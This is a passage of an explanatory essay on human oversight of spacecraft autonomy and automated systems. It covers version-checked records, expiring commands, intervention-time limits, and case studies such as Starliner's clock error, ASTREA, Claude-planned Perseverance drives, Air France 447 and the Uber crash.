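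The record is useful only if it is accurate, and operators are most likely to neglect it when they are busy, such as during an unscheduled contact to deal with a problem. The ground software could reduce their work by filling in the record whenever they send a manual command, but it can't always determine how long they intend to stay in control.

Engineers can also use the record to catch decisions based on old information. Each entry gets a version number, which increases whenever the entry changes. A command includes the version number its sender saw, and the flight software rejects the command if that number is out of date.

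If the changes occur at random, the chance of such a refusal is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the age of the information when the command arrives, and T is the average time between changes. If operators act on telemetry that is 30 minutes old and the agent changes the entry every two hours on average, the spacecraft will refuse about 22% of their commands. If each piece of equipment had its own version number, a change to the camera would not block a command to the radio. Emergency commands should skip the check, because an order to close a leaking valve is still right even if the record has changed.

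### Locks that expire

Unlike a record, a lock prevents the other side from acting. Its main drawback is that it leaves equipment idle. A ten-minute contact with a 15-minute margin on either side would reserve the transceiver for 40 minutes, and an agent could not use it during the margins even if the contact ended early.

Someone may also forget to release a lock, or lose contact before doing so. A lock on equipment such as a radio should therefore expire unless its holder renews it. But a lock that protects against a physical danger should last until the danger has gone. Operators need another way to release it if the sensor that confirms this has failed. If a lock on Nauka's thrusters had expired after an hour, the module could have fired them while still in the wrong mode.

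Two locks can also block each other. Suppose the agent has reserved the satellite's pointing and the operators have reserved the radio. If each also needs what the other has reserved, neither can proceed. Engineers can prevent this by making both sides reserve equipment in the same order, so that whoever gets the pointing first also gets the radio. The drawback is that each side sometimes has to reserve the pointing before it needs it.

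### Announcements and replanning

Unlike a lock, an announcement doesn't stop anyone from working. On the MAX, a message that MCAS was moving the stabiliser would have given the pilots the cause of the movement, which the other alerts left out. But every message takes attention, and people can learn to ignore a system that announces each routine change. Announcements are most useful when control passes between a person and software, or when software acts against what a person is doing.

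Before making a change that could be dangerous, the software should announce it and wait for confirmation. For example, Moscow could have required Nauka to report its docked mode before anyone enabled its thrusters. Waiting is a poor choice if the software has to act within a second, and it does not help if no one is in contact to answer.

When a person acts without warning, the agent has to replan, because a planner that ignored manual commands would soon be working from a false record. The mistake on Earth Observing-1 was that the planner permanently deleted activities because of a temporary change. A planner could keep a list of the activities it has dropped and try to restore them whenever the conflict that caused their deletion disappears.

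This takes memory and processing time, and the plan may change back and forth if the equipment's state does. It also made sense for CASPER not to insert a contact at the last minute, because the preparations might not have been complete in time. The planner therefore needs a cut-off time for restoring activities, and the operators need a message when an activity passes it. If the operators had received such a message during the unscheduled contact on January 31, they could have arranged a replacement contact before they switched the transceiver off.

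## When oversight arrives too late

A warning that the planner has deleted a contact helps only while the operators can still arrange another one. More generally, people on the ground can prevent harm only if:

t_detect + t_down + t_decide + t_up + t_act < t_harm

Here t_detect is how long the fault takes to show in the telemetry, and t_down is how long the telemetry takes to reach the ground. t_decide is how long the team needs to understand the problem and prepare a response. t_up is how long the command takes to reach the spacecraft, and t_act is how long the spacecraft needs to carry it out. t_harm is the time from the start of the fault to the damage. Both t_down and t_up include any wait for a contact.

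Preparing a response can take longer than choosing one. Controllers can generally change a stored setting on the International Space Station within 24 hours, according to *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021). Several groups have to verify the new value, and the changed software may need hours of simulator runs. For Boeing's Starliner capsule, which reaches the station in one to three days, controllers had to make such changes within 4 hours in some situations. A completely new flight plan would normally take many months, so they prepared sequences for likely emergencies before the flight.

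### Mars and low Earth orbit

Suppose a radio signal takes 12 minutes to travel each way between Mars and Earth. A fault shows in the telemetry after 2 minutes, the team needs 20 minutes to respond, and the spacecraft carries out the command in 1 minute. The whole process, from fault to completed command, takes 47 minutes. That leaves plenty of time if a failed heater will let a fuel line freeze in three hours. But the team can't help a rover sliding towards a ledge it will reach in five minutes, because even with an instant decision the process would take 27 minutes.

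The command must also suit the spacecraft's state when the command arrives, 44 minutes after the spacecraft sent the telemetry. If the telemetry shows a battery at 40% and falling by half a percentage point a minute, the battery will be down to 18% by then.

In low Earth orbit, the signal delay is negligible, but a command may have to wait hours for a contact. With eight evenly spaced contacts a day, one begins every three hours. If each lasts about ten minutes, a team that responds in eight minutes can send its command during the contact in which it learns of the fault, while a team that needs half an hour has to wait for the next one. The table gives the chance that the command arrives in time if the fault begins at a random moment, ignoring the few minutes of the contact itself.

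| Time from fault to harm | Team responds within the contact | Team needs the next contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 100% | 33% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 100% |

Shortening the response from 30 minutes to 8 therefore saves three hours, while shortening it from two hours to 30 minutes saves nothing.

Real contacts are rarely so evenly spaced. If one of the eight gaps lasts eight hours, the average gap is still three hours, but a third of faults will begin during the eight-hour gap.

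### A language model supervising a controller

Oversight can also come too late when the supervisor is onboard software. On Earth Observing-1, CASPER was too late to withdraw an image program that it had already sent to the executive. An experiment on the International Space Station found in September 2025 that a language model can be even slower.

*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes the system, which ran on a computer outside the station's Columbus module. Fifteen of the computer's 16 processor cores ran a heavy artificial workload. A learned controller changed their speed and switched them on and off. Its goal was to do as much computing as possible without letting any sensor exceed 57 °C. The controller kept learning while it ran, and one setting determined how much it explored, or how readily it tried different actions instead of repeating those that had worked.

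The language model controlled only this exploration setting and had no command for the cores themselves. At the end of each cycle, it received a short summary of how long the controller had kept the temperature below the limit, how fast the temperature had changed, and how much of the time it had been within a degree of the limit. The model could then raise, lower, keep or reset the setting.

In a test of twelve prompts, the model took between about 40 seconds and more than 8 minutes to answer, partly because it had only the sixteenth core to run on. Meanwhile, the controller kept running with the old setting and applied the new one when it arrived.

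ASTREA worked well with a 60-minute cycle in a ground laboratory, where the temperature changed slowly. Over 24 hours, temperature violations fell from about 89 with the controller alone to 51. The station is a harsher environment, with about 45 minutes of sunlight and 45 minutes of shade in each orbit. The figures below are averages, with the standard deviation after each.

| | Controller alone | With the model, 15-minute cycle | With the model, 90-minute cycle |
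|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature violations | 66 ± 24 | 82 ± 33 | 22 ± 9 |
| Average time between violations, in control steps | 450 ± 296 | 364 ± 190 | 1,555 ± 824 |
| Processor use | 40% ± 18 | 23% ± 3 | 48% ± 11 |

Mousist attributes the poor result of the short cycle partly to outdated advice. Suppose a 15-minute cycle starts as the station enters sunlight and every answer takes 8 minutes. The answer based on the first 15 minutes applies from minute 23 to 38, when the station is still in sunlight. The next applies from minute 38 to 53, although the shade begins at minute 45. The last answer based on sunlight applies from minute 53 to 68, entirely in the shade. For just over half of each orbit, the controller would use a setting chosen for the opposite conditions.

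A faster model would solve only part of this problem. If every answer took 40 seconds, the share would still be about 35%, because collecting the data takes 15 minutes. The 90-minute cycle avoids the problem because each answer draws on one full orbit and applies to the next, which is usually similar. Since the advice is for a whole orbit rather than for sunlight or shade alone, an 8-minute delay matters much less.

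### How strong the ASTREA result is

Mousist doesn't state the number of runs, but averages such as 22.33 violations suggest three runs for each arrangement. If so, the difference between 66 and 82 has a standard error of about 24, which is larger than the difference itself, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The fall from 66 to 22 is about three times its standard error, which is stronger evidence of a real change but still weak with so few runs.

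Both comparisons also use the same baseline figures, apparently from one set of runs. The station's heating varies over weeks with the angle of the sun, and a baseline from different days would not account for that.

The longer cycle also gave the model six times as much data for each answer and cut the number of answers from as many as 96 a day to 16, so the controller had longer to adapt to each setting. To isolate the effect of timing, a cleaner experiment would keep the 90-minute cycle and delay the answers by different amounts.

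It is also unclear whether the job needed a language model. The instructions already stated which range of settings suited each level of processor use. A short conventional program could have applied those rules in a fraction of a second, but the experiment did not include one.

Late advice could plausibly have caused the extra violations, but the flight doesn't prove that it did. Telling a controller to experiment may be sensible while the equipment is cool and a mistake eight minutes later, when it is heating up. A reviewer who looked only at the model's permitted actions might have missed this and called the model harmless, since it couldn't switch on a core or raise the temperature limit. An authority limit should therefore also set a maximum age for the information behind an action.

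### Starliner's wrong clock

On December 20, 2019, Boeing launched Starliner on an uncrewed test flight to the space station. The rocket released the capsule where it was supposed to, and the capsule then had to fire its own engines to reach a stable orbit. SpaceNews reported that this burn was due 31 minutes after liftoff.

The burn didn't happen because the capsule's mission clock was about 11 hours ahead. A joint review by NASA and Boeing found that Starliner's software had copied the time from the rocket too early. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time during the final part of the countdown. Because the clock was wrong, the software calculated a burn time that had already passed. Small thrusters also wasted propellant holding a precise alignment that the capsule didn't need at that moment.

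The controllers in Houston had trained for automation failures and sent commands for a manual burn, but the radio link kept dropping out, and they could not get all the commands on board before the burn began. According to Dempsey and colleagues, who are NASA flight directors, one program started the burn while another was still keeping the solar panels pointed at the sun, so the engines fired in an inefficient direction and used still more propellant. The controllers ended the burn once the capsule was at a safe altitude.

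The intervention saved the Starliner capsule, which reached a stable orbit and landed in New Mexico two days later. But it came too late for the capsule to dock with the station, because getting there and returning would have taken slightly more propellant than the capsule had left.

Explanations for the poor radio link changed. On launch day, NASA's administrator suggested that the capsule had been between two relay satellites, according to *How Bad Luck Foiled Efforts to Get Starliner Back on Course*. GeekWire reported that Boeing thought the clock error and the misfirings had left the capsule in the wrong position for its antennas to lock on to the satellites. The review later identified radio interference as the technical cause, and Boeing agreed to install a filter.

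The interference finding is the most reliable because it came from a longer investigation. But Boeing's early explanation describes a danger operators should plan for, in which one fault both creates an emergency and delays the response. If a spacecraft is pointing the wrong way, an operator who assumes a normal radio link when calculating t_up may be far too optimistic.

An onboard check could have caught the clock error much sooner than the ground did. Dempsey and colleagues say that Starliner's programs had cross-checks elsewhere but not here, and that Boeing would add them for the next flight. Even a simple rule against burn times in the past would have revealed the problem. The software would then have needed another way to find the time, or a way to calculate the burn from the spacecraft's current position.

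Starliner could also have waited to carry out the manual commands until all of them had arrived. It would then have pointed in the right direction before starting the burn. But on a bad link, the last command might never arrive, and a poorly aimed burn is better than none if the capsule still needs to reach orbit.

### Commands that expire

Over the oceans, air traffic controllers send many instructions to aircraft as text messages by satellite. In 2017, the Iridium satellite network delivered some of these messages several hours late. The network would keep trying to deliver a message for up to 24 hours, according to NBAA (2017), an American business aviation association. At least one crew acknowledged an instruction meant for a flight the same aircraft had made almost a day earlier, and changed altitude. The aircraft climbed 1,000 feet, according to OPSGROUP, which publishes safety information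 for flight crews.

NBAA says that pilots could see a time stamp on these messages, but IFALPA (2017), the international pilots' federation, says that crews had no information about when a controller had sent a message. Whether crews can see the time may depend on the aircraft, and a busy crew can overlook it even when it is visible.

The remedy was an automatic timer. A controller sends the maximum message age in seconds, and the crew enters it into the aircraft's equipment. Code7700, a website for pilots, notes that some aircraft don't have these timers, and their crews have to tell the controller. OPSGROUP advises going back to voice if anything goes wrong.

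Spacecraft commands and an agent's advice can carry an expiry time as well. An expiry time also protects against changes that nobody records, such as a tank slowly cooling, which a version number on a shared record would miss. The right limit depends on how fast the relevant conditions change. ASTREA's settings, for example, could expire whenever the station passes between sunlight and shade. With a 15-minute cycle and answers that take 8 minutes, the controller would then have no valid advice about half the time. It would need a fallback, such as the automatic adjustment it used when it worked alone.

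Expiry times also depend on an accurate clock. If a spacecraft's clock is 11 hours ahead, every new command will appear to be 11 hours old, and the spacecraft may reject the commands that would rescue it. A command to correct the clock or stop an engine should therefore work whatever its apparent age.

### Choosing when to act

Slow advice worked in ASTREA's 90-minute cycle because one orbit resembles the next. It would be much less useful for a problem that doesn't repeat, such as a failing heat pipe, because the equipment might overheat before the model had a full orbit of data.

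Operators can also schedule risky activities around contacts. Suppose a battery test could cause damage within an hour if it goes wrong. If the test begins 20 minutes before a contact, the team has about 40 minutes to stop it once the contact starts. If it begins 20 minutes after a contact starts, the next contact is two hours and 40 minutes away. But eight contacts a day provide only eight good times to start, and other activities may need them too.

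### When no answer comes

If an agent has to ask for approval, its designers must decide what it does when nobody replies. On its 2019 flight, Starliner was supposed to stop outside a protected zone around the space station and go closer only after controllers had checked its performance and sent a command to continue. If the link had failed, the capsule would have stayed outside. This is a good default near a crewed station, but holding position uses propellant, so a spacecraft can't do it forever.

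Another arrangement lets the agent proceed unless a person vetoes its plan within a set time, as at level 6 of Sheridan's scale. This is risky when the link is unreliable, because the agent can't tell whether the operators agree or never received the plan. It should treat silence as consent only if it has confirmation that the plan arrived, or if the plan is the safest option anyway.

The agent must also calculate how long to wait for an answer. In the Mars example, an answer takes 46 minutes to arrive and another minute to carry out. If a dying battery will cause harm after 60 minutes, and switching off instruments takes 1 minute, the spacecraft can wait until minute 59 before switching them off on its own. But if harm will come after 40 minutes, waiting until minute 39 only wastes power, because the answer can't arrive in time. The spacecraft should switch off the instruments immediately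 and then report the action.

### Delegating only the fast part

An operator can often leave the urgent part of a decision to software and keep the rest. Suppose a tank on the Mars spacecraft leaks 1% of its original fuel every minute. The spacecraft would lose almost half its fuel if it waited 47 minutes for a command, but almost none if software closed a valve within ten seconds. The team could then spend days deciding whether to reopen the valve or use another tank. The software doesn't need authority over the whole fuel system to close the valve.

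Starliner's designers similarly divided the decision to abort a launch. If the rocket fails catastrophically, an automatic system triggers the abort because a person would be too slow. If the cabin leaks, the crew or ground controllers decide, because an abort is itself dangerous and there is more time to consider it. The 2019 flight carried no crew, so ground controllers took over most of the crew's role. Dempsey and colleagues say that this was practical only where the controllers had enough time to notice a problem and respond. For a few problems that would develop faster, such as a computer failure near the space station, Boeing changed the software so that the capsule would abort its approach automatically.

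Some actions that must be taken quickly can also be dangerous. Closing a valve is usually a safe response to a leak, but during an engine burn it could leave the spacecraft on the wrong course. Burns near the space station have to be calculated quickly, so a computer does it, but a wrong answer could send the capsule into the station. For Starliner's 2019 flight, controllers therefore planned to run the raw measurements from the capsule's sensors through separate navigation software on the ground. They could start this check well before the capsule came close to the station, while they still had time to stop it.

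## Human review and emergency takeover

When Starliner's controllers checked the capsule's navigation on the ground, they were reviewing a decision before the spacecraft acted on it. In an emergency takeover, the vehicle keeps moving while a person works out what is wrong. People call both human oversight, but they tend to fail for different reasons. A reviewer usually has time to look again but may stop looking carefully, while someone taking over may be fully alert and still lack the time, information or practice to do it.

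### Two drives on Mars

On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and then 246 metres on Mars along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover.

Human planners normally study the terrain and place waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. At each waypoint, the rover starts a new set of instructions. For these two drives, Claude received high-resolution images from an orbiter and slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

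Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL's rovers already used.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to ensure the commands were compatible with the flight software, and Anthropic says it also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the route. The number of variables shows how closely the simulation followed the rover's internal state, but it is much weaker evidence that the simulated terrain was accurate, because any rock missing from the map would also be missing from the simulation.

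Engineers also reviewed the plans themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. The one change Anthropic describes was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there.

JPL and Anthropic disagree about that information. JPL says that Claude used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. But according to a caption in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, human drivers set the first part of the December 10 route using pictures the rover took of the ground ahead. This fits Anthropic's version better, and it means JPL's claim that Claude created the route "without the input of human route planners" is too strong.

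### What the rover still decided

Between waypoints, the rover's onboard navigation program, AutoNav, chose the path, but only inside marked areas called keep-in zones. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows it comparing possible paths from moment to moment during the second drive, while the rover built a height map of the ground. The decisions on December 10 were divided roughly like this:

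| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| First part of the route | Human drivers |
| Waypoints for the rest | Claude, with changes by the engineers |
| Whether to send the plan | Engineers |
| Exact path between waypoints | AutoNav, inside the keep-in zones |

AutoNav makes the drives safer, but it also makes Claude's plan harder to judge from the result. In a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, a straight route of 520 metres became a drive of 759 metres. NASA attributes much of the difference to AutoNav steering around rocks that were not visible in the orbiter images used for planning. If Claude had sent the rover towards such a rock in December, AutoNav would probably have avoided it and the drive would still have counted as a success.

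Slippery ground is harder to deal with. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma et al., 2026) describes a climb called Summerland Trail. The planning team expected an easy drive because the slope was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the wheels got very little traction, and many drives ended in faults. Drivers eventually got the rover up by heading for rockier ground and trying methods such as driving backwards and across the slope.

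No language model was involved in that mistake. Experienced people looked at the slope and thought it was fine, so they would presumably have approved the same route if Claude had proposed it.

### What two supervised drives can show

The drives show that a language model can plan a Mars route that engineers are willing to send after review and that the rover can complete.

The two drives provide almost no evidence about how often Claude would plan a bad route. Even a planner whose routes failed three times out of four would complete two in a row 1 time in 16. The drives also do not show that Claude plans better than people. Perseverance had already driven 411.7 metres in a single day in June 2025, and no human-planned drive covered the same ground.

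The published accounts also leave out the details most useful for judging the model. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says how many waypoints engineers moved or what would have happened if they had sent Claude's first version. The engineers predict that Claude will halve route-planning time, but it isn't clear whether that includes the time for review.

No further drives appear to have been reported. In August, Brown (2026) still referred to two demonstrations in *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*. The same month, Loupia (2026) wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, which could mean further work on the ground or just the December drives.

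Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, reducing it by 53%, and that because of budget cuts, the team could replace only 40% of them. That implies the team shrank from 47 people to about 32. A smaller team benefits more from faster, automatic planning but has fewer people to check the plans.

Review time is already tight on some drives. NASA says that when planners prepare three days of driving at once, they have to create and review all the commands in a single planning day, without knowing exactly where the first day's drive will end. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* gives the rover's longest drive without human review as about 700 metres, much further than either of Claude's routes.

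### When a better agent makes review worse

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad, and reviewers miss 20% of the bad ones, so two get through. The agent then improves and makes only 5 bad proposals, but the reviewers have relaxed and miss 60% of them, so three get through.

| | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 10 | 5 |
| Missed by reviewers | 20% | 60% |
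| Caught | 8 | 2 |
| Carried out | 2 | 3 |
| Review time per error caught, at ten minutes a proposal | 21 hours | 83 hours |

These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the reviewers get much worse. If the agent makes half as many errors, the improvement disappears only if the reviewers' miss rate at least doubles.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for target objects in a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. But the number missed per 1,000 images still fell from 16 to 3 when targets went from one in ten images to one in a hundred. Rarity alone is therefore unlikely to make a better agent more dangerous. Something else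 would also have to weaken the review, most obviously misplaced trust in the agent.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking other evidence. A person may follow bad advice or fail to notice a problem because the computer gave no warning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 44 doctors and six written cases. One group saw correct advice from a language model, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the first, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI. Doctors might check advice more carefully with a real patient than with a written case.

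*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people that was closer to the supervision of agents. A language model planned everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and participants could take part in both planning and execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary. However, participants easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. People reviewing a Mars route could make the same mistake, because a wrong waypoint looks much like a right one on the map.

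There is also evidence from people who supervise agents in their normal work. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 93% of its permission requests. They may have approved by habit, or 93% of the requests may have been fine. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is sensible if they can undo the agent's mistakes but would be a poor model for approving engine burns.

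### The ironies of automation

Watching for trouble is itself difficult. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest.

Automation also takes away the practice operators need to do those parts well. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and an operator who rarely controls the plant has a poorer sense of how it is behaving. Yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong, and therefore needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may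 need the greatest investment in training.

Anthropic expects nearly the opposite at JPL, and lists less time spent on training as a benefit. This may be right for routine drives, but if Claude plans those, the drivers will be left with slopes like Summerland Trail and will have had less practice for them.

The best-known attempt to measure the trade-off is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014). The paper combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage, or if it also handles later stages such as choosing an action.

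More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear once the software went from analysing information to selecting actions, as Claude did when it went from identifying boulder fields to choosing the waypoints.

The meta-analysis summarised its results by statistical significance, so it gives better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. The effects may be weaker among professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator. Experienced operators may know the plant well enough to keep track of it even when software makes many of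 the decisions.

### Air France 447

None of the three professional pilots on Air France flight 447 recovered control after the automation disconnected. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency describes the sequence of events in its final report (BEA, 2012).

Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting outside the cockpit. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew would probably have been fine if they had roughly held its pitch and thrust. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

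Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

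The pilots had several minutes, but more time might not have helped. They had to understand what was happening after the autopilot returned control to them without an explanation. BEA found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

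| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It changes the classification several times and fails to predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognises the danger but holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

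Uber had added the one-second pause to reduce unnecessary braking. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, so it relied on the operator in an emergency. At the car's final speed of about 39 miles an hour, the alert came 3.5 metres before the impact.

The operator had been watching a video on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the gradual loss of attention while supervising a system that usually works. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at them.

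The operator neglected her job, but Uber had also made the job easy to neglect, and its software gave her almost no warning.

### How long it takes to regain control

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds to respond to a request or a hazard. They were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a device such as a phone. At 39 miles an hour, a car travels about 47 metres in that time, more than ten times the distance the Uber operator had after the alert.

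An average is a poor basis for a deadline because about half of drivers may need longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, a car must generally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it starts to stop by itself. Some of the drivers in the simulator would have missed a 10-second deadline.

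People also don't regain full control as soon as they touch the controls. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most such figures come from simulators, where participants know something is likely to happen. A driver who has gone months without a takeover may well be slower.

Spacecraft controllers can't use these numbers directly. They usually have longer to respond, but they must work from telemetry and may never have seen the fault before. Their takeover time should therefore be measured in exercises with unexpected faults, up to the point when the spacecraft is stable, not just until someone sends the first command.

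### Independent calculation

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may look mainly for reasons to accept it. One remedy is to have the reviewer work out an answer before seeing the agent's. For a rover, the reviewer could plan a route separately and then investigate wherever it differs from the agent's.

Having drivers plan a complete second route for every drive would take more time than Claude saves. If Claude halves the planning time, planning both routes would take 150% of the current time. Planning a second route for one drive in five would bring the average to 70%. It would also keep the drivers in practice and show how often Claude's routes differ from theirs.

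Software can do part of the checking too. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about routes from a conventional planner and can rerun the planner under different conditions. Its answers give a reviewer specific results to check. In one example, 99.5% of 200 simulated runs finished within the 24-hour limit. In another, visiting the sites in a different order took 24.45 hours, which exceeded the limit.

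The assistant's explanations also need checking. Another language model judged 90.9% of its answers to be faithful to the planner's results, but the figure fell to 65.3% when the two models swapped roles. Even a faithful explanation can describe a bad plan if the planner has the wrong map. The study did not test what matters most here, whether people catch more errors with the assistant.

### Seeded errors

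Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A spacecraft team could similarly add known errors, such as a waypoint in a sand ripple, to an agent's proposals.

Adding false proposals makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers notice real ones, and it lets the operator measure how often reviewers miss them. With only 5 bad proposals in 1,000, the operator may take years to discover that reviewers miss most of them. If the operator adds 20 false proposals and reviewers miss 12, the estimated miss rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is imprecise but already a clear warning. This estimate would also be better evidence than a signature on each approval that people can guard against overreliance, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

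Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded errors and still miss real ones. A seeded error could also reach the spacecraft if someone approves it, so separate software has to remove it before transmission, and that software becomes another critical part of the command path.

### Regular manual practice

The BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying, including stalls at high altitude. Practice should also cover diagnosis. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, the Air France 447 crew's main problem was understanding what the aircraft was doing.

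Practising on a real spacecraft uses time and may put it at risk, so teams have to do most exercises in a simulator. They can learn the wrong lesson if the simulator shares the designers' mistakes, as Earth Observing-1's did. Bainbridge also noted that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Teams can still practise general methods, such as finding a stable state first and looking for two independent readings that agree.

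### Reviewing fewer actions

If reviewers start approving proposals out of habit because there are too many, the operator can reserve review for the actions with the worst consequences. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 5 are bad, and that 100 of the 1,000 are consequential, including 2 of the bad ones. Reviewers who check everything and miss 60% of the bad proposals let through an average of 1.2 serious errors and 1.8 minor ones. If they check only the 100 consequential proposals and miss 20% of the bad ones, they let through an average of 0.4 serious errors and all 3 minor ones.

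The total rises from 3 to 3.4, but the number of serious errors falls by two-thirds, and the team has a tenth as many proposals to review. This is probably the best of the four remedies when the minor errors really are minor. It also leaves time for the other remedies, such as planning some routes independently.

The weak point of human review is deciding which proposals are consequential. A team that sorted drives by apparent difficulty would have considered Summerland Trail routine. It is safer to sort them by what the rover could lose if the ground is worse than it looks. A drive the rover can easily reverse needs less attention than one down a slope it might not be able to climb back up.

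## Safe mode, and missions without a way to intervene

Reviewers can miss a bad decision, and a person who takes over may be too late to correct it. The vehicle then depends on its fallback, the prepared response to an agent failure. A fallback has to detect the failure, bring the vehicle into a state it can maintain, and leave people able to recover the vehicle.

A crashed agent is fairly easy to recognise. Engineers can require the agent to reset a timer every few seconds, and if it stops, the flight software takes control. But an agent that makes bad plans will keep resetting the timer, so the flight software also has to monitor the vehicle itself, for example by checking whether the battery is charging and the solar panels face the sun.

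Safe mode must begin while the spacecraft can still reach a safe state. Suppose safe mode uses 150 watts and the spacecraft may need two hours to turn its solar panels to the sun. It will use 300 watt-hours, so with a 1,000 watt-hour battery, safe mode has to begin before the charge falls below 30%. Starting at 50% would leave a larger margin but interrupt normal work more often.

### Entering and leaving safe mode

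Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, had a fairly typical way of entering safe mode. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, lists the steps:

1. Switch the control computer, sensors and thrusters to their spares.
2. Fire the thrusters to slow any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second.
3. Search for the sun with a sun sensor, turning about each axis in succession if necessary.
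4. Face the sun and rotate slowly about that direction, which keeps the satellite steady and uses little fuel.

Switching everything to spares means the software doesn't have to work out which unit failed. If the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, it turns slowly and waits for sunlight before it searches.

Safe mode normally leaves on the receiver, a transmitter, essential heaters and the systems that keep the spacecraft pointed at the sun. It turns off the instruments, and it should turn off the agent too, because operators can't diagnose a spacecraft while the agent keeps changing its plans.

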